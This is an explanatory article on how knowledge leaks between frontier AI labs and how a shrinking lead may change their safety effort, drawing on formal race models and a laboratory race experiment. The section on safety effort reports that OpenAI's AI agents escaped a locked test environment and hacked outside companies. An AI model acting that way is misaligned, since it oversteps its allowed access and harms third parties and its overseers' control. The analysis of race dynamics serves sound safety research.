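# Knowledge leakage between AI labs and the pressure to compromise on safety

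## What leaks between AI labs and why its effect on safety is disputed

Knowledge leakage occurs when a company's valuable private knowledge reaches a rival without the company's consent or without full payment. It happens in every industry that does research, as engineers change jobs, competitors take products apart, and occasionally someone steals a design. In artificial intelligence (AI), it matters most among the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models available, or models close to them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are American examples. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are Chinese labs that follow close behind.

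Leaks among these companies affect safety as well as profits. Many of the people who build frontier models think the models could do great harm, and how carefully a lab builds them depends partly on how close its rivals are. Some people expect leakage to make labs careless, because it shrinks the lead that gives the front-runner time to be careful. Others expect it to make labs less likely to rush, because nobody gains much by hurrying to a discovery that everyone else will soon have.

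### What labs keep private and how it gets out

A lab makes a model by running a training program that adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. To produce the weights, the lab relies on training techniques (the methods and settings of the training run), a data recipe (which text, images and exercises go in, and in what proportions), code, and research plans, which include a record of what the lab has tried without success.

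The security plan on Anthropic's website (2026), first published in October 2024, gives an idea of what a lab thinks is worth guarding. An employee's clearance level determines their access to training techniques. Access to model weights requires approval from more than one person, and the security team plants fake weights as bait for intruders. These measures do little to stop departing researchers from taking tacit knowledge with them. Tacit knowledge is the know-how in people's judgement and habits that they cannot fully write down, such as a sense of which small experiment deserves a large and expensive run.

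In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson collect examples of most of the ways knowledge leaks from AI labs. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, and DeepSeek built some of its own models on them. Meta then reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques. Anthropic has described campaigns of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs to acquire some of its abilities. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its models, through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Arbel and Tokson also mention the poaching of researchers and at least one known breach in which intruders stole a major AI company's data.

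Publication belongs on the list even though the lab chooses it, since rivals use the result without paying. Economists call such unpaid benefits spillovers.

| Asset | Staff moves | Theft | Distillation | Publication or open release | Rumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training techniques | Yes, with the tacit part | The written part | Hints only | Yes, if the paper is detailed | Word that an approach works |
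| Data recipe | From memory | Yes | Partly: outputs become training data | Seldom in full | Hints only |
| Code | Ideas behind it, from memory | Yes | No | Yes, if the lab releases it | No |
| Model weights | No: far too large to remember | Yes | An imitation of the model's behaviour | Yes, if the lab releases them | No |
| Research plans and progress | Yes | Yes | No | After the event | Yes |

The gaps in the table matter as much as the entries because they show what each kind of leak doesn't transfer. A lab that copies a rival's model by distillation gets some of that model's abilities but may still not know how to build the next one. Hiring three of the rival's senior researchers doesn't give a lab a model right away, but it may learn from them which failed approaches to avoid over the next two years.

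### Lead, safety effort and competitive safety pressure

A lead is the time, in months, that a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. OpenAI's lead in reasoning models was therefore about four months by release date, but it may have been longer, because a lab can finish a model well before releasing it. In *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, Anthropic put American models "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones and thought a lead of 12 to 24 months was possible if the US government acted against distillation and closed the gaps in its controls on advanced chips.

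Safety effort is the time, computing power and staff that a lab spends on making its models less dangerous, including delays to a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That pause counts as safety effort because OpenAI gave up training time, even if it spent no extra money.

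Competitive safety pressure is the pressure to reduce safety effort for fear of falling behind a rival. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' capability got far ahead of its safety research. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Fear of rivals was probably not the only reason. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research group, gives a further justification for the change. Under the old rules, it argues, the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger very burdensome measures or even a pause.

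The pressure affects several leading labs. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of such labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They said "intense competitive pressure" prevents any lab from slowing down alone.

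### Two arguments that point in opposite directions

The argument that leakage reduces safety effort is that a leak shrinks the leading lab's lead, and with it the time available for safety work. Suppose lab A is nine months ahead of lab B and wants to spend four extra months testing its next model. It would still release the model five months before B. But if B obtains enough of A's techniques through a leak to save six months of work, A's lead falls to three months, and the same four months of testing would put it a month behind. A would then have to cut back the tests or give up first place.

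At least one lab has written the argument into its own rules. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises that if it is clearly first to a very capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a leak big enough to erase the lead would release Anthropic from it. Anthropic could still choose to wait, and the policy states that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. In its May policy paper, Anthropic applies the same argument to countries, saying that if Chinese labs catch up or nearly catch up, companies on both sides will feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing. Anthropic competes with those labs and wants tighter controls on them, so it has an interest in making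 this argument.

A lead helps safety only if the leading lab uses it for safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and another lab might use its lead to build an even stronger model.

Leakage can also make labs more careful, because it shrinks the reward for getting ahead. Suppose that B, in the earlier example, always gets hold of A's methods and catches up three months after A releases anything. A is considering skipping the four months of testing. Without leakage, skipping them would give A four more months alone on the market. With leakage, B also releases four months earlier, so A's time alone stays at three months. A still gets its revenue sooner, but it has lost the main reason to hurry.

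Arbel and Tokson apply this reasoning to the United States and China. They argue that AI knowledge is "leaky", so racing ahead often speeds up competitors instead of leaving them behind, and a lead is worth much less than politicians suppose. They concede that some technologies don't leak this way. The makers of stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have kept their leads for decades, because those leads depend on factories, capital and tacit manufacturing skill. How closely frontier AI resembles these technologies is disputed, because much of it depends on scarce chips.

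The economist Gan (2026) formally models a race among three labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would wipe out the stakes of all three. With Gan's illustrative numbers, racing labs cross the last and most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interest would extend it to 69 months. If every lab instead published its capability findings immediately, the labs would choose to slow to the coordinated pace. This is because no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance everyone's models, so each would bear all the danger that its research added.

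That result depends on complete and instant sharing. As Gan points out, real releases come late and leave things out. Foreign rivals also read them. Gan also holds each lab's safety work fixed, so the model covers how fast labs go but does not cover whether they would test more or less.

Both arguments can be right, and they fit different kinds of event. The loss of time affects a lead that a lab already has, while the loss of reward affects leads that labs expect to win later. If a thief gets into A's servers once and A fixes the hole, A loses months of its lead, but the reward for the next breakthrough stays about the same. A law that voids noncompete agreements, which bar workers from joining or founding a competitor for a set time after leaving, changes what every lab expects for years, so the reward could shrink a good deal.

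### Leaked techniques and leaked news

A leaked technique changes what a rival lab can do. News about who is ahead can also leak, and by changing what the rival believes, it can make the rival either more or less willing to compromise on safety.

OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked when it released the model. According to Arbel and Tokson, the release still showed that the approach could succeed at scale, and competitors shifted their efforts toward a goal they now knew was achievable. News of this kind can shorten a lead almost as much as learning a technique can, because it helps followers avoid exploring approaches that fail.

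Even a safety warning can speed up a rival lab's research. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a lab that warns the public about a dangerous capability it has verified. The warning helps defenders prepare, but it also signals to a competitor how far the lab has got, which may lead the competitor to make its next research investment sooner.

On the other hand, a cautious leader that knows nothing about its rivals might assume that one is close behind and hurry. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only when the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and news that every rival is a year behind would help meet that condition. So a rule that stopped techniques from leaking but let labs see one another's general progress could do more for safety effort than a rule that stopped both.

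### The questions to answer, in order

No study has measured how leakage affects the safety effort of AI labs, and there is little direct evidence even on competitive pressure in general. In the closest experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. Each round, players chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which had a higher immediate payoff but a growing risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead. The preregistered predictions failed, and this pattern came from later exploration of the data, so it is more a lead for further work than an established finding. The game also had no leaks. A leak would narrow the gap between the players, which by this pattern should make the leader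 less careful and the follower more careful.

Anyone judging a real leak, or a rule that would change how much leaks, therefore has to reason in steps and use evidence from other industries where there is none from AI. The order of the steps matters because each answer limits how large the next one can be.

1. What leaked, and can the rival use it? Stolen weights work at once for anyone with enough chips to run them. A training technique helps only a lab with the staff and computing power to apply it, and Anthropic maintains that a shortage of chips is what holds Chinese labs back. If the leaked knowledge is a safety method, the rival's use of it may be welcome: Amodei counts on competitors adopting the ones that Anthropic publishes.

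2. How many months of lead does the leader lose? The right comparison is with the date at which the rival would have got there anyway. A secret that the rival was three weeks from discovering is worth three weeks, however valuable it looks.

3. How does safety effort respond to the smaller lead? The follower's response counts as well as the leader's, and formal models of races disagree about whether a close race is the more dangerous kind.

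4. How does the reward for racing respond? This depends mostly on whether labs now expect their future discoveries to leak too, and how soon.

5. Does the lab spend more on security, and at what cost? Better security protects the lead and keeps dangerous models away from criminals. It also takes staff and money, and it can hide information from people who might have spotted a problem. Until July 2026 Anthropic's policy required the company to show its full, unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now requires a minimum of 200 employees, and Anthropic gives as its reason that some of the material is too sensitive to circulate more widely in a fast-growing company.

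## Estimating how much of a lead a leak removes

A leak shortens a lab's lead by the time it saves the rival, which is usually less than the time the leader spent on the discovery. For some techniques, published estimates of AI progress allow a rough calculation of the saving in months.

### Whether the rival can use what leaked

Economists call a firm's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it its *absorptive capacity*. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, whose 1990 paper made the term standard, argued that this ability comes mostly from related knowledge the firm already has. A firm's own research therefore produces discoveries and also helps the firm understand what its competitors discover.

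An AI lab's absorptive capacity depends on skilled staff, data and computing power. A rival that obtains the written recipe for a reasoning model still needs engineers who can work out why a training run is failing, a skill that is largely tacit. It also needs a large stock of problems for the model to practise on and the chips to run the training. These inputs are complements, so each is more useful to a lab that has plenty of the others, and a severe shortage of one can make the leak almost useless.

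A shortage of chips holds many followers back. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Labs use most of their computing power for experiments, so a leaked recipe should save a follower a lot of it by showing which experiments to skip. Yet MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that copying hasn't spared them the cost of research, though the two labs may also be testing their own ideas.

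Some techniques also do more for labs with more chips. As the blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, the advantage of the transformer over the older LSTM design grows with the scale of training. If such a technique leaks to a small lab, that lab will gain less from it than the leader did.

Even a lab that knows exactly what to do has to train a new model, which takes perhaps three months. If a technique leaks a week after a rival starts its biggest training run of the year, the rival may have to wait for the next run to use it.

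### When the rival would have found it anyway

Followers can often reproduce a breakthrough without secret information once they know it is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek took four months, so a leak of OpenAI's methods could have saved it at most four months if it happened the day o1 came out, and at most one month if it happened three months later.

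The research firm SemiAnalysis describes the gap between open and closed models as a cycle. A frontier lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model, other labs identify the main advances and reverse-engineer them, and the gap closes until the next jump. If that is right, a leak removes the most lead just before the leader's release, when rivals may not know that the approach works, and very little late in the cycle.

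### Converting an efficiency gain into months

Many of a lab's secrets are ways to get the same capability from less computing power. If researchers know how fast this kind of efficiency normally improves, they can estimate how many months of lead a leaked technique removes.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate from the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They put all the models on a single capability scale and assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* as follows:

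*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computing power helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. *k* averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

At that rate, a technique that doubles efficiency is worth 12 × ln 2 / ln 6, or about 4.6 months of algorithmic progress. This is the right figure for a rival that can't get more chips, because it can progress only through better algorithms. A rival that is also buying chips moves faster. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year in total. Doubling efficiency adds 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12 units, which a rival advancing at that rate would gain in 2.5 months anyway.

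By these numbers, algorithms account for a little over half of total progress. The blog post *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% or 80%. The higher the share, the less the rival's ability to buy chips affects this calculation.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Estimates across the three Llama families range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, and at fiftyfold a doubling is worth only two months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year, based on the models that used the least computing power to reach each level of capability. This measure seems better suited to a follower, which only has to match what already exists, but some of the models in the comparison used a great deal of computing power for what they could do, which makes their successors look unusually efficient. Part of the fall in computing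 power needed may also come from leakage, in which case the rate overstates how fast a follower would move without it.

The latest evidence is about how fast capabilities are advancing, rather than efficiency. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. Ho and colleagues measured a frontier pace of 0.69 units a year from April 2024 on, and doubling that gives roughly 1.4 units a year.

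| Assumed pace of the rival's progress | Months that a doubling of efficiency is worth |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms only, 6× a year | 4.6 |
| Better algorithms only, 9× a year (the most efficient models) | 3.8 |
| Catching up with existing models, 16× to 60× a year | 3.0 to 2.0 |
| Better algorithms and more chips, 0.55 units a year | 2.5 |
| The same, at the pace since April 2024 | 2.0 |
| Twice that pace, as at Anthropic in late 2026 | 1.0 |

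A lead is the time a rival needs to catch up, so its length depends on the rival's pace. The last row applies only to a rival that has sped up as much as Anthropic has. A lab without strong internal models to help with its research would take longer to cover the same ground, so the leak would save it more time.

These figures are upper bounds, since the rival might have found the technique soon anyway. Suppose the doubling is worth 4.6 months, but the technique would have reached the rival in three months without the leak. The leak then saves the rival at most three months. After that, the rival is back on its old schedule, unless it used the early start to gain a lasting advantage, such as by moving researchers to another problem or earning revenue to buy chips.

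### How far apart the labs are

Losing three months matters much more to a lab that is four months ahead than to one that is 14 months ahead. The most useful public measure of a lead is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies the method of Ho and colleagues to a growing set of benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points converts roughly into months. The scores below are from Epoch AI's data of May 2026.

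| Lab | Public model | Score | Range | Months behind OpenAI at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 6.6 |

The ranges of the four American labs overlap so much that their order could easily be different. But the scores do support a gap of at most a few months between these labs, so a single good leak could have changed which of them was ahead.

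For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from about three in October 2025. It also reports the gap as eight points, which would take almost seven months to gain at 14 points a year. The two figures probably differ partly because the lag in months is backward-looking, measuring how long ago a leading model reached the score that open models have now. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had beaten Kimi K2.6's score five months before Kimi came out in April 2026, but Kimi was still more than six months' normal progress behind GPT-5.5 Pro. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) also distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking gaps. The lead that matters for safety is the forward-looking gap, which is the time open models would need to reach the current best score.

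Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and found that open models are four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Labs can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably more accurate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly in September.

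User votes show a much smaller gap. The Arena ratings rank models by how often people prefer their answers. Stanford HAI (2026) reported March 2026 ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic's best model, 1,481 for OpenAI's and 1,449 for Alibaba's. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time. Stanford HAI concluded that the gap between the US and China had "effectively closed". That may be true for everyday questions, which a slightly weaker model can answer about as well. The ratings provide little evidence about long research and programming tasks, where a lead would matter most for safety.

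In December 2026 the gap looked wider. The AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports scores on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 62 each, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top Chinese model, came twelfth with 47. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth until late October, when the firm added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that labs can't see in advance. Its ranking fell because the tests improved. The scores don't show how many months the 18-point gap between Claude and Kimi represents.

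All these gaps already reflect years of leakage. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning researchers. They want to know how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. A follower that relies largely on the leader's work would slow down too, while one with strong research of its own would keep catching up.

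### What public models hide

Labs finish models before they release them, and they release some of them only narrowly. The Anthropic model in the table above is Claude Opus 4.7, but Anthropic had already built a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners.

Suppose lab A finishes a model in January, uses it internally and releases it in June. Lab B finishes an equally good model in October and releases it immediately. The releases are four months apart, but A's real lead was nine months. If A's methods leaked in February, B could save up to eight months, twice what the release dates suggest. Release dates can also overstate the lead. If B had finished its model in March and held it back until October, A's real lead would have been only two months.

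Outsiders can seldom check estimates of a lab's lead. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Redactions meant to prevent leakage therefore also make it harder to judge the size of Anthropic's lead.

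OpenAI has since published the trend in its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve and noted that labs rarely share such data. Pretraining loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so it can't show which lab is ahead.

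### The part of a lead that techniques can't remove

A lead comes partly from knowing things that rivals don't and partly from having more chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a lab with more computing power can stay ahead even when knowledge spreads freely. In the paper's model, performance depends on how much a developer spends on computing power and how efficiently chips and algorithms turn that spending into performance.

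A gain in efficiency has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given capability gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that each developer gets a better model for the same money. The biggest spender therefore reaches a new capability first, and has usually built something better by the time smaller developers can afford it. This lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader in that task has almost no room to improve and others catch up.

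In the basic version of the model, everyone gets each improvement at the same time. A leak helps only the follower, because the leader already has the technique. It can eliminate the part of the lead that came from secret knowledge, but not the part that came from chips.

Ho and colleagues' estimates give a rough size for the lead that remains after a leak. Ten times the training computation adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units of capability, which equals a little over eight months of frontier progress. Using the separate values of *k* for the three Llama families gives six to ten months. So a lab with a tenfold advantage in training computation would keep a lead of more than half a year even if all its techniques leaked.

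DeepSeek's R1 is a reason not to rely on this too heavily. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI may have used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks four months later. DeepSeek's researchers are very good at saving computing power, and reasoning was new enough for followers to make large gains quickly. Epoch AI still doubts that copying techniques can generally make up for a tenfold shortage of chips. Distillation probably narrows the gap further.

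Pilz and colleagues also wrote that, with labs publishing less, efficiency gains "now primarily spread through employees switching companies". OpenAI, for example, had described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. The claim about employees appears in a footnote, without data on how many researchers moved or what they took with them.

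It was a reasonable reading of 2023, but it doesn't describe 2026 well. Labs reconstructed reasoning models from scraps of public information, and Chinese labs began to publish the weights of strong models, which American labs can study. Researchers still carry knowledge in both directions when they change jobs. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to the smaller French lab Mistral and from universities to the richest companies, but it has no separate figure for what these moves contribute. Hiring may well remain the main way to get the tacit part of a technique that its owner has never published or released in a product.

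## Predicting what a smaller lead does to safety effort

Losing three months of lead affects safety only if it changes how the labs behave. Formal models of races give different predictions about that change, mainly because they differ on whether the follower has a chance of winning by being careless.

### Why a leader cuts safety when its lead shrinks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, using the winner's *s*.

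A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, as long as they do so safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So the follower overtakes only if

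*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ / *e*

The most safety the leader can afford is therefore

*s* = min(1, Δ / *e*)

With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5 without being overtaken. The follower would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.1 to win, and winning that way is worth no more to it than the leader's victory (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). If a leak halves the gap to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

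Suppose total safety takes ten months of extra work, so that each 0.1 of safety takes a month. The gap of 0.4 is then a four-month lead. The leader spends five months on safety, which is more than its whole lead, because the follower also fears a disaster and would spend a month on its own precautions. After the leak, the lead is two months and the leader spends two and a half months on safety, so losing two months of lead cuts its safety work by two and a half months.

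The damage depends heavily on enmity, as the formula shows for the same leak:

| Enmity | Risk of disaster with a gap of 0.4 | Risk after a leak halves the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 60% | 80% |

The leak does the most harm at an enmity of 0.4, where the leader's advantage was barely large enough for total safety before the leak. At 0.2, the remaining advantage is still more than enough, so the leader does not change its safety effort. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's matters in the derivation, because the follower decides whether a careless victory is worth having.

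Only the gap between the top two teams matters in this version of the model, so a leak that lifts a lab from fifth place to fourth doesn't change the leader's safety. Adding teams always raises the risk, because the second team is then likely to be closer to the first.

The risk also depends on how much speed a team gains by skipping precautions. For two teams with an enmity of 0.8, the average risk is 75% if each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 0.6. If the range is 0 to 2, differences in capability are large compared with the speed a team can gain by skipping precautions, and the average risk falls to about 35%. So if full testing would take a lab only a few weeks, even a short lead leaves time for most of it, and only a large leak would do much harm.

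### Why a follower may gamble when it is behind

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader always wins, so the follower's carelessness never causes a disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, drops that assumption and finds that a close race is sometimes safer.

Two states race over many rounds, gradually learning about a technology. In each round, a state can deploy it or wait. If it deploys, it can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's by *e*, the enmity, which is less than 1.

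Here a state that is behind can deploy a crude version and still win. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the crude version has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of failing harmlessly. If it fails harmlessly, or if the follower waits, the leader wins safely. The follower's loss is 1 in a disaster and equal to its enmity if the leader wins. With an enmity of 0.8, the follower loses 0.8 by waiting and an average of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 by deploying, so it deploys. With an enmity of 0.2, it loses 0.2 by waiting and an average of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22 by deploying, so it waits.

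In this simplified case, the gamble is worth taking when the enmity, multiplied by the chance that the attempt ends the race one way or the other (here 40%), exceeds the chance of disaster. Stafford and colleagues derive a condition of the same form for the full model. If the technology's risks and rate of progress meet certain requirements, a gap is more dangerous than a tie when that product is above a threshold, and a tie is more dangerous when it is somewhat below.

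Suppose a leak brings the follower up to the leader's level of knowledge. The follower can then get the same performance as before from a version it understands better. This makes a follower that was already gambling safer, but it makes deployment attractive to one that was waiting.

| The follower before the leak | What it does after catching up | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Very low enmity, waits for mastery | Still waits | No change |
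| Moderate enmity, waits because its version is too risky | Deploys, as does the leader | Rises |
| High enmity, but too far behind for a gamble to work | Becomes a serious competitor and deploys | Rises |
| High enmity, able to win with a crude version | Replaces the crude version with a safer one | Falls |

The leader can reinforce the effect in the last row. While a follower is gambling, the leader may deploy early too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues compare the safest equilibrium in each situation, so rivals that coordinate badly could run higher risks than the table shows.

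Which model fits a given leak depends partly on how much luck affects who wins the race. If computing power and staff largely determine the winner, a follower gains little from a reckless attempt, and Armstrong and colleagues' formula is the better guide. A reckless attempt by the follower becomes a real danger when a single lucky success could decide the race.

The safer outcome in the last row also requires the leak to convey understanding. In the draft, knowledge both makes a state more capable and makes any given version safer. Detailed training methods, or a researcher who knows why earlier runs went wrong, might do both for an AI lab. Stolen weights provide capability but not necessarily understanding. A desperate follower that steals them could have a more powerful model that it still doesn't know how to control.

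The leading American labs are at most a few months apart, so it is hard to see any of them as desperate to catch up. If knowledge leaks from one to another, the prediction that the leader cuts back on safety seems more plausible. Chinese labs are further behind. Whether a leak would calm them or encourage them to race harder depends on how bad an American victory looks to Beijing and whether a lab with a weaker model could still gain a decisive advantage, both of which are hard to measure.

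Stafford and colleagues also extend the model to three racers. When enmity and the chances of a crude version are both intermediate, a race with two leaders and one follower can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader. That arrangement somewhat resembles a group of American labs with Chinese labs behind them. A leak that ends it could raise the risk, whether by creating a single leader or by letting the follower catch up.

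### Leaks that add a competitor

A leak can also bring a new lab into the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how the number of competitors affects safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. In the paper's model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

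If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share of those resources into speed, and the risk that AGI brings catastrophe goes up. Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative for the firms, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

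Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety also depends on the critical number of firms. With few firms in the race, extra resources can lower the risk of catastrophe because firms can spend more on both safety and speed. Above the critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

Leaking a technique that saves computing power is rather like giving the lab that receives it extra resources. In a race with few firms, that lab might therefore put some of the saving into safety. But this extends the result beyond what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modelled, because a leak helps only the follower. The leader may still cut its own precautions in response to the stronger rival.

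Economists disagree about whether a new competitor makes matters worse. In Polborn (2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, danger arises once there are two competitors, but additional ones make everyone less reckless. All players end up equally reckless even if some want the prize more than others, and the most reckless player alone determines which outcomes are stable. In that model, whether a leak reaches an unusually reckless lab matters more than how many labs it reaches.

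### What people did in a laboratory race

In the paired race game of Fernández Domingos and Han, each player took the role of a company developing a technology. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth it had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a small payoff in every round:

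| Player's move | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (one step forward) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe (one and a half steps) | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe moves therefore earned more right away, whatever the rival did, but at the end a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had made unsafe moves, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had made unsafe moves in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

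The researchers had predicted that players would choose safe moves more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. They had also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it didn't.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that players imitated their rivals. In their fullest regression, a rival's unsafe move in the previous round multiplied a player's odds of an unsafe move by about 1.8 (log-odds coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002), if the player's last move was safe and their position in the race was average.

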